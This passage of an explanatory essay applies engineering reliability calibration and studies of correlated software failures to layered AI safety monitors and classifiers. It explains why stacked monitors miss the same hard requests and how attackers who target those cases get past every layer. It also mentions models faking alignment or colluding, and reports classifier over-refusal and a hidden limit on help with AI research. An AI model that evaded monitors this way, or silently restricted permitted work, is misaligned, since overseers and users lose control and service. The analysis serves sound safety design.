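Judgment still affected the numbers. The best factor for a building's own weight was about 1.1, but the team used 1.2 because it doubted that engineers would accept such a low figure. It fitted the strength factors with 1.2 already in place, so this extra caution did not add to the total on average. The team also gave snow a factor of 0.2 during earthquakes, although the calculation suggested almost zero. This made some designs stronger than the target required, but the team reported it openly, so a later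 committee can remove it.

Squaring the differences penalizes a member that is too strong as much as one that is too weak by the same amount. Committees can instead use a formula that penalizes falling short of the target more than exceeding it, which Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019) also tested in *Calibrating Partial Factors*. Finkel thought the public had the same preference about chemicals. A committee can include this preference once, in the fitting formula, without exaggerating the loads.

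The new factors made American bridges much more consistent in reliability. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, calculated β for girders of different lengths, spacings and materials. Under the old code, β ranged from 1.85 to 4.36, so the least reliable girder was about 5,000 times as likely to fail as the most reliable. Under the new code, β ranged from 3.68 to 4.49, which reduced that ratio to about 30.

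Partial factors also reveal the mistake in the tower example. When wind counteracts weight, the engineer multiplies the wind by 1.3 and the weight by 0.9, because a lighter tower is more dangerous in this case. The net pull becomes 650 − 360 = 290 pounds per square inch. The concrete can withstand only 200, so the design fails the check.

### Giving each uncertainty its share

A target for the whole member doesn't by itself prevent margins from piling up, because different committees still set the factors for loads and strengths. Suppose a beam's strength and load are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 4 tonnes for strength and 3 tonnes for load. The standard deviation of the difference between them is √(4² + 3²) = 5 tonnes, so the mean strength must exceed the mean load by 3.8 × 5 = 19 tonnes to reach a β of 3.8.

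If each committee applied the full 3.8 to its own quantity, they would make the same error as multiplying 95th percentiles. The gap would be 3.8 × 4 + 3.8 × 3 = 26.6 tonnes, the actual β would be 5.3, and failure would be more than 1,000 times less likely than intended.

Sensitivity factors prevent it. A variable's sensitivity factor, α, is its standard deviation divided by the combined one. It is 4/5 = 0.8 for the strength and 3/5 = 0.6 for the load. Each committee then multiplies the target by its own factor:

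- **design strength** = mean strength − 0.8 × 3.8 × 4, or 12.2 tonnes below the mean;
- **design load** = mean load + 0.6 × 3.8 × 3, or 6.8 tonnes above the mean.

The two margins add up to 19 tonnes, exactly the gap required. This works for any standard deviations, because the squares of the sensitivity factors always add up to 1. A more uncertain variable gets a larger share of the margin. For one steel beam, the National Bureau of Standards calculated sensitivity factors of 0.87 for the steel's strength and 0.50 for the beam's dimensions, so the strength accounted for about three-quarters of the uncertainty.

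Calculating these factors for every design would be slow, and the committee responsible for steel would need to know which loads each beam will carry. The Eurocode therefore suggests fixed values of about 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load. In the example, they give a gap of 20.1 tonnes and a β of 4.0, slightly above the target. The actual strength has about a 1 in 850 chance of being below its design value, and the load has about a 1 in 260 chance of exceeding its design value. Both are much more likely than the failure the code is meant to prevent, which has a target probability of about 1 in 14,000. If a committee required 1 in 14,000 for both strength and load, it would be counting the same protection twice.

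Fixed shares work badly when one variable dominates. If the strength had a standard deviation of 10 tonnes and the load only 1, factors of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a β of 3.3 instead of 3.8. In such lopsided cases, EN 1990 raises the dominant variable's factor to 1 and lowers the other to 0.4. (An AI developer could divide a margin between its evaluators and its monitors in a similar way.)

### One extreme load at a time

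Most buildings have to withstand several loads that change over time and rarely peak together. If two loads each reach their highest level in 50 years on a single random day, the chance that both peaks fall on the same day is about one in 18,000. Designing for every peak at once would waste a lot of material.

Older codes dealt with this by applying a flat reduction. When wind was included, American rules typically let engineers reduce the total load by a quarter. Canada's code reduced the combined effect of two varying loads by 30%, and of three by 40%. But a flat reduction can remove protection a building needs. If people and furniture only press down on a column and the wind alone bends it, the Canadian rule for two loads covers only 70% of the wind's bending effect, even though the wind could reach full strength when the building is half empty.

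The National Bureau of Standards instead used Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the worst total occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at ordinary values. An engineer puts each load at its extreme in turn and designs for the largest total. For example, suppose a column carries 100 tonnes of weight and the code specifies 50 tonnes for people and furniture and 50 for wind:

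| Assumption | Calculation | Total in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at its extreme | 1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 50 + 1.3 × 50 | 265 |
| People and furniture at their extreme | 1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 50 | 200 |
| Wind at its extreme, ordinary occupancy | 1.2 × 100 + 1.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 | 210 |

The engineer designs for 210 tonnes, about a fifth less than if every load were at its worst.

The rule can understate the total if two loads are likely to peak together, or if the worst case occurs when both are near, but not at, their peaks. The National Bureau of Standards accepted it because research had found it a good approximation in many practical cases, and because buildings often fail when one load becomes extreme. It would be a poor rule for loads with a common cause, such as the wind and waves of one storm hitting an offshore platform.

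### How far to trust the targets

Engineers call these failure probabilities "notional", meaning that they are useful for comparing designs but don't predict how many will fail. Galambos warned against confusing them with actual failures, which he attributed to errors and omissions that the calculation leaves out. EN 1990's target, a β of 3.8 over 50 years for structures whose failure would have medium consequences, is also notional. Data on extreme events are also scarce. Nadolski and colleagues explain that engineers often have to choose the shape of a distribution from theory or convention, and that different choices give different values of β. A committee therefore can't safely take a target from one study and apply it with another study's distributions.

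Calculated failure probabilities for bridges can be far from experience. ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a magazine column by the engineer Dennis Mertz, reports that the American bridge code aims for a β of 3.5, or a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 for each member. Some older short bridges have a β of only 1.5, which implies 6 failures in 100, yet engineers don't consider them unsafe.

This is partly because codes mostly check individual members. When one girder in a bridge starts to fail, the deck can pass some of its load to the girders beside it, so the bridge may stand even though the calculation counts a failure. JRC, the European Commission's research service, also considers whole structures normally more reliable than their members. But that depends on whether the members can share the load. If a structure has ten members, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing,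 and the loss of any one would bring it down, its chance of collapse is about 1 in 100. A reliability target for members doesn't distinguish this structure from the bridge.

The targets come mainly from past practice. The bridge code's target of 2 in 10,000 was roughly the average for bridges designed under the previous code, whose safety factors were based on judgment. ASPIRE therefore calls the level of safety "still relatively subjective". If older bridges were stronger than they needed to be, calibrating the target to them preserved the excess strength. Nowak and Kaszyńska acknowledge that an existing code with no reported problems may be conservative, but they still consider it a good reference in practice because the data needed to find the best target are hard to get.

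The alternative is to compare the cost of more safety with the harm it would prevent. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, proposes targets derived mostly in this way. Nowak and Kaszyńska recommend a β about 1.0 lower for existing structures than for new ones because strengthening a finished bridge costs much more than designing a stronger one. Some people will be uncomfortable with letting an old bridge be less safe than a new one, but explicit targets let them see the difference and debate it.

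Europe has not achieved uniform reliability either. BSI, the British standards body, notes that countries can choose the values of some factors in EN 1990. Under their choices, JRC found values of β from 2.9 for a type of floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. Nadolski and colleagues calculated that the recommended partial factors for steel structures give less reliability than the code's target. In *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, Slobbe (2022) writes that the Eurocode committees for individual materials still don't generally calibrate their formulas this way, probably because the method seems too complex. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe a continuing debate about the targets and load factors for the next generation of Eurocodes.

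### What AI developers don't have

Even with these weaknesses, structural engineers could calibrate their codes because they had many accepted designs and long records of what those designs had to withstand. They had counted the furniture in offices, tested beams until they failed, and measured extreme winds at 129 American airports. AI developers have nothing comparable for serious misuse. They have known about some dangerous abilities for only a few years, and the worst outcomes have not happened, so they have little basis for estimating a mean or a standard deviation. They also disagree about what counts as a failure, whereas engineers can define the point at which a beam yields or a column buckles.

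AI models are also less stable than building materials. A batch of steel made this year behaves much like one made ten years ago, so old tests remain useful. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, each with different abilities. Three months without disastrous misuse is weaker evidence that a model is safe than 50 years of use is for a bridge. Writers of structural codes are slow to accept even familiar materials in new roles. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova et al., 2024), for example, lists glass among the new materials in the second generation of Eurocodes.

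The most important difference may be that snow falls on strong and weak roofs alike, while attackers look for the weakest safeguard and tell each other what works. Their behavior violates the assumption in the formula for β that load and strength are independent. After researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's classifiers, its earlier record was no longer a good guide to its performance against people who knew the method. Better safeguards can also change the load by discouraging casual attackers and leaving the more determined ones. A developer that estimated the load from past attempts would have to update the estimate every time it changed the design.

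According to NIST's history, judgment works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because engineers have time to learn from failures. Trial and error is harder to defend when the technology changes rapidly, especially if one error could be catastrophic. AI developers therefore have good reason to state a target and show how each margin contributes to it instead of relying on judgment, even if their first values of β would be little more than organized guesses.

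They would also need someone to do the work. Ellingwood, who led the project at the National Bureau of Standards, doubted that the American load factors would have succeeded under any other organization, because engineers saw the Bureau as representing the whole profession instead of one industry. He was not a neutral judge, but the steel, concrete and timber industries did accept common factors. AI developers still set most of their margins separately, and each holds much of the data that a common calibration would need.

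## Misses and false alarms when monitors are stacked

A developer that can't calibrate one safeguard precisely can still add more. An extra layer catches some of what the others miss, but it also hinders some people who mean no harm. The size of both effects depends on how much the layers' mistakes overlap.

### The cascade formulas

In the simplest cascade, every request goes through every monitor, and any monitor can block it. A harmful request succeeds only if all the monitors miss it, and a harmless request gets an answer only if none of them flags it. If *n* monitors make mistakes independently, with miss rates *m*₁ to *m*ₙ and false alarm rates *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, then

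total miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

total false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ)

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) uses both formulas to model a company's defenses against hackers. With these formulas, three monitors that each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones have a total miss rate of 0.1% and a total false alarm rate of 2.97%. A fourth monitor of the same quality would cut the miss rate to 0.01% and raise the false alarm rate by slightly less than one percentage point, so adding it looks well worthwhile.

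However, the formula for misses is much less reliable than the one for false alarms. If three monitors each flag 1% of harmless requests, together they flag 1% if they always flag the same requests and 3% if they never flag the same one, so assuming independence can't be far wrong. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful requests, the formula gives a total miss rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate could be anything from 0 to 10%, or up to 100 times the calculated figure.

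### Why hard cases get past every layer

Monitors can fail together even if separate teams built them without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, while studying programs for NASA. Some critical systems run several programs, written separately to the same specification, and act on the majority's answer. Engineers had often assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

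Eckhardt and Lee gave each input *x* a difficulty, θ(*x*), which is the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. For monitors, θ(*x*) can stand for the chance that a monitor misses harmful request *x*. A monitor's miss rate is then the average of θ over all harmful requests. Two monitors both miss a particular request with probability θ², so

chance that both miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

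Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term of the probability that both monitors miss a request. The second term is the variance in difficulty across requests, which is zero only if every request is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only in that case.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to catch and each monitor misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each monitor misses half of them. A single monitor's miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

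| Monitors | Total miss rate if independent | True total miss rate | Share of missed requests that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.63% | Over 99.9% |

With three monitors, the true miss rate is about 60 times what the product formula gives. The first monitor catches nearly all the easy harmful requests, so most of the harmful requests that reach the second are hard ones. Each later monitor catches only half of the harmful requests that reach it, although it would catch 94% in tests on a normal mixture of easy and hard ones.

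A developer that looks only at individual miss rates could easily choose an improvement that barely changes the combined miss rate. If engineers eliminate all misses on easy requests, each monitor's miss rate falls from 5.9% to 5.0%, but the combined rate for three monitors stays at 1.25%. If they instead reduce misses on hard requests from 50% to 40%, each monitor's rate falls to 4.9%, almost the same improvement, and the combined rate falls by about half, to 0.64%.

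Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the mixture of inputs stays the same over time, which is reasonable for many machines but not for attackers. If attackers learn which requests are hard and send only those, 12.5% will get past all three monitors, ten times the total miss rate for the original mixture.

The model also assumes that all the programs come from one population of programmers, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Different kinds of monitors may have different hard cases. Suppose that each of two monitors finds one tenth of harmful requests hard, missing half of those and 1% of the rest, and that the two hard tenths don't overlap. Together they miss 0.11% of harmful requests, compared with 0.35% if their misses were independent. The best partner for a monitor is therefore one that does well on the requests the first monitor misses, even if the partner's overall miss rate is unimpressive.

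Developers can lose this diversity when they improve their monitors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where testing and correcting programs makes them more reliable but may also make them more alike. If a developer retrains every monitor on the same list of known attacks, the attacks that still succeed will tend to be ones missing from the list, which every monitor may miss.

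### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

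Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases.

If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

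A second program would still have been very useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the average program failed in 702 cases and the average pair failed together in 13. If one correct program in a pair is enough, the second program prevents 98% of failures. But if failures were independent, the average pair would have failed together in 0.36 cases, so multiplying the individual failure rates understates the risk of joint failure by a factor of about 36.

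About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but considered only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience in this type of work, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

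Programs with the same fault didn't always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. A list of shared weaknesses can therefore suggest which layers might fail together, but measuring how often they do requires testing them on the same cases.

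Knight and Leveson limited their claims because they had tested only short programs for one problem, written by students who mostly had little professional experience. They claimed that redundancy may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misstating its findings.

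Showing that layers do fail independently is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even for a modest target, such as 95% confidence that two monitors both miss the same request in fewer than one in 10,000 harmful requests, a developer would need to test about 30,000 realistic harmful requests without a single joint miss.

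### Shared failures among alignment methods

Dung and Mai asked which conditions could defeat several alignment methods at once. Alignment methods try to make a model safe in the first place, mostly through training, whereas monitors watch what it does. They compared seven methods against seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to pay for safety or accept weaker performance;
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
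- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- a model that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The cheapest methods share the most failure conditions. Training a model on human ratings may fail under five of the seven conditions, all except unwillingness to pay and collusion. Training it on another AI's ratings may fail under the same five and also under collusion, as may "weak-to-strong" training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. A developer that uses all three still hasn't covered any of the five conditions they share.

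The most promising combination is debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. If it works, it can expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It may not work on a model that learned to pretend early, but it doesn't depend on judging answers and isn't vulnerable to collusion. According to Dung and Mai's table, dangerous behavior in new situations is the only condition that could clearly cause both methods to fail. It could also cause every other method to fail except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

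Developers can't put these results into the product formula. Each entry in the table records only whether a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, so a 2% chance and a 90% chance get the same entry. Two methods may also share a weakness but rarely fail at the same time, as with the cosine fault. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has yet combined debate with the training of a leading general model. The analysis is more useful for choosing what to develop and test next than for estimating how safe a combination is. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures for gates that check an AI agent's actions, and found that two AI judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while fixed rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

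### Almost every flag is wrong

Suppose three independent monitors each flag 1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million harmless requests, at least one monitor flags 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, which is about 297,000. If people also send ten harmful requests and the monitors catch all of them, only about one in 30,000 flagged requests is harmful. At two minutes per flagged request, reviewing them all would take about 9,900 hours.

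Even with better monitors, most flags would be false alarms, because harmful requests are so rare. With a false alarm rate of 0.01% each, the three monitors would still flag about 3,000 harmless requests, or 300 for every harmful one. For half the flags to be correct, the combined false alarm rate would have to be one in a million.

A developer could instead block a request only when at least two of the three monitors flag it. False alarms would fall from 297,000 to about 3,000. But in the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the total miss rate would rise from 1.25% to 5.0%, which is only slightly better than a single monitor's 5.9%.

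### When reviewers can't keep up

Adding a monitor can reduce the number of harmful requests a developer stops if people have to check the flags. Suppose staff can review 1,000 flags a day, and the developer blocks a request only after someone reviews it. One monitor flags 1,000 requests a day, including eight of the ten harmful ones. If reviewers make no mistakes, they stop all eight.

The developer then adds a monitor that flags 4,000 other requests a day, including one of the two harmful requests that had been getting through. The monitors now flag nine of the ten harmful requests, but staff can review only one flag in five. If they choose at random, they stop an average of 1.8 harmful requests a day instead of eight.

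Once reviewers are at capacity, the number of harmful requests they stop is the number of flags they can review multiplied by the share of those flags that are correct. The old monitor is right once in 125 flags and the new one once in 4,000, so adding the new monitor's flags to the queue lowers that share, and reviewers stop fewer harmful requests. They could avoid this by always reviewing the old monitor's flags first, but then the new monitor would add nothing until they had spare time.

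Aljumaily and colleagues make the opposite assumption about flags that nobody reviews. In their model, the system acts on those flags automatically, and reviewers can only cancel some of them. If a share *p* of flags gets a review and reviewers correctly confirm a share *d* of real attacks, then

share of attacks stopped = share flagged × [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*)]

Reviewing more flags reduces false alarms, but it also lets more attacks through, because reviewers sometimes clear a real one. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated three layers with reviewers who confirm 90% of attacks. Raising the share of flags reviewed from 12% to 100% reduced the share of attacks stopped from 97.1% to 88.5% and the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%.

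The paper concludes that reviewing every flag is not the best way to detect attacks. This is true in its model, but full review may still be the better choice overall. If 2% of events are attacks, as the paper assumes, then among 10,000 events full review lets through about 17 more attacks and prevents nearly 1,170 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed attack does less harm than about 68 false alarms, which is probably true for spam but clearly not for help with a biological weapon. The simulation uses invented detection rates and assumes the layers are independent, so its percentages are weak evidence about any real system.

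A developer therefore needs to decide what happens to a flagged request that nobody has time to review. If the system allows it, extra flags can let real attacks through unreviewed. If the system blocks it, a shortage of reviewers means that users have harmless requests blocked.

### Setting thresholds together

Most monitors score each request and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the model by Aljumaily and colleagues, the best threshold for a single monitor depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If missing an attack is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

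Applying such a rule separately to each monitor wastes effort, because it treats every miss as if no other monitor could catch it. For example, suppose a developer wants three monitors to together miss at most 1% of harmful requests. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three possible settings. It assumes false alarms are independent, and gives the misses both for independent monitors and for monitors whose scores on harmful requests have a correlation of 0.5.

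| Each monitor's miss rate | Total misses if independent | Total misses with correlation of 0.5 | False alarms per 10 million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 112,000 |
| 7.6% | 0.04% | 1% | 5,400 |
| 21.5% | 1% | 5.7% | 380 |

If the developer gives each team the same 1% target, the monitors produce 112,000 false alarms. Conservatism compounds again here because every team sets its threshold as if its monitor were the only one. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer could let each monitor miss 7.6% and still meet its overall target, and harmless users would trigger about a twentieth as many false alarms.

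A developer that trusted the product formula would choose 21.5% and end up missing 5.7% of harmful requests. To set thresholds together, it needs to know how often the monitors fail together, which can't be worked out from even accurate separate miss rates. The most direct way to find out is to run all the monitors on the same harmful requests and count how many get past every one.

Stacked monitors don't need equal false alarm rates. Suppose a developer can accept a total false alarm rate of 1% and splits it equally between two independent monitors. At 0.5% each, the first misses 10% of the cases it should flag and the second misses 30%, so together they miss 3%. If the developer lowers the first monitor's false alarm rate to 0.2% and raises the second's to 0.8%, their miss rates might change to 20% and 10%. Together they would then miss 2%, with about as many false alarms as before. Neither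 monitor's team could have found this split alone, because it requires the first monitor to miss more.

Aljumaily and colleagues add a limit on reviewers' time to the same calculation. They choose the threshold that maximizes the benefit of stopping attacks minus the costs of false alarms and review, without producing more flags than reviewers can handle. A team can't do this calculation if it sets its threshold before anyone knows how many flags the other monitors produce.

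### What false alarms have cost Anthropic's users

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional" classifiers, which are trained using written rules about what to allow, cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An increase that small could still affect many users, because if the figure is right, it means 38,000 extra refusals in every 10 million harmless requests.

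The first version also added 23% to computing costs. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a replacement that refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic put its extra computing cost at about 1%. A probe that uses very little compute screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

This arrangement swaps the two cascade formulas. The probe can't cause a refusal by itself, so a harmless request is refused only if both stages flag it, while a harmful one gets through if either stage misses it. For example, a probe with a 5% false alarm rate and a classifier with a 1% rate would together refuse 0.05% of harmless requests if their errors were independent. If the probe missed 1% of harmful requests and the classifier 4%, the total miss rate would be about 5%. The developer should therefore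 let the probe raise many false alarms to keep its misses low. Because requests vary in difficulty, a harmless one that the probe flags is more likely than most to be flagged by the classifier, which would raise the combined false alarm rate above 0.05%.

Fable 5's classifiers cover much more than the earlier ones and have correspondingly greater drawbacks. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. Anthropic reported that this affected less than 5% of sessions, a figure that can't be compared directly with the share of requests refused. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being diverted, a diversion would occur in about 5% of sessions with 20 requests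 and 71% of sessions with 500. Diversions are also concentrated among people who work on the covered subjects, so the rate for biologists can be high even when the average is low.

Sending a request to a weaker model is less bad for the user than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold. If a diversion is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the monitor should flag requests that are only about a tenth as likely to be harmful as those that would justify a refusal. Opus 4.8 is still capable, so a user with a simple question may lose very little, but one who needs Fable's full ability loses most of what they came for.

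The diversion can also last longer than the request that caused it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a web page or a file can cause a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the weaker model and Opus 5.5 also divert or block requests, though a narrower set, so some users have to get past a second layer of safeguards.

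Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, even when the model has produced no output, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. These charges apply to requests blocked by the biology, copying and AI development classifiers, which had its lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before any output. This policy is sensible because it limits the charges to flags that are least likely to be mistakes, although some harmless users still pay.

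Users can't report a false alarm if they don't know it happened. One of Fable 5's original safeguards invisibly limited the model's help with developing advanced AI. After an outcry, Anthropic decided within days of the launch to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

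The false alarm rate has since fallen in some areas. After the August update to the biology classifier, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

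Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier flags something it was not supposed to block. After the August update, Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because people could use the answers to help or to harm. If a scientist developing a vaccine asks a harmless question on these topics, the scientist gets the weaker model, but this does not count as a false positive because the classifier worked as intended. An AI developer could reduce its reported false positives to zero and still divert many legitimate users.

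Exempting trusted users addresses this problem better than changing the threshold. Anthropic gave selected cybersecurity organizations access to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to let some biology researchers use Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Other programs offer vetted security and life science professionals less restrictive versions of Anthropic's models.

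If 1% of users account for half of all false alarms, exempting them halves the total without making it easier for anyone else to misuse the model. Checking who someone is also differs from checking what they ask, so a user whose disguised request passes the classifiers may still fail the identity check. But an attacker who takes over an exempt account faces fewer layers than an ordinary user, so exempt accounts are the most useful to steal.

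False alarms also made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some of their test prompts or the weaker model answered instead. Some testers also withheld private prompts because Anthropic now stores all traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false alarms.

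## How strict requirements affect a developer's priorities and reporting

Users bear most of the burden of false alarms, but strict safety requirements also burden the developer. The staff who must meet the requirements often work alongside the people whose estimates trigger them. Anthropic's experience since May 2025 is unusually well documented because the company applied a strict rule, later dropped part of it, and let one of the people responsible explain why in public.

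### Stronger safeguards without a finding of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required ASL-3 once it could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It had ruled out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

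The protections included classifiers to block help with weapons. They were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards and let a user extract a long series of instructions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started this work before it had a model that needed it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

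### The grey zone

Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. He added that despite a lot of work since then, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, because he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and led the rewrite he was defending.

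He uses the term "grey zone" for cases where nobody has shown that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The zone exists because people disagree about which of the two has to be shown. Under Anthropic's rule, doubt was a reason to act, while most governments and competitors want evidence of danger before they make large sacrifices. Weak evidence meets neither standard, so a model can stay in the grey zone for as long as the evidence remains weak.

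Karnofsky thinks he and METR overlooked this in 2023. They had imagined a single line that a developer would cross early enough to prevent serious harm, but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments. If the zone is wide, no such line exists. A developer that pauses when it enters the zone has no convincing evidence, and Karnofsky expected most people to see the pause as a false alarm.

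### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether AI could help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus, one of the risks behind ASL-3. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Anthropic's models included the Opus 4 series, so the trial covered the model that had prompted ASL-3.

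Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

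The share of people who completed all three tasks did not differ significantly between those with AI (four people, 5.2%) and those without it (five people, 6.6%). But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

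This range is an example of the grey zone. Suppose a developer counts a doubling of a novice's chances as serious help. The range includes 2, but it also includes 1, which would mean that AI has no effect. The developer has to keep its safeguards because it can't rule out serious help, but it also can't demonstrate serious help, so a skeptical government has no reason to act.

A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would be expensive. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the success rate they found without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 500 people. Developers also release new models while researchers work, and they had done so by the time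 the results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended.

There are other reasons not to read the result as proof of safety. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and someone better at it might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. (One of their funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

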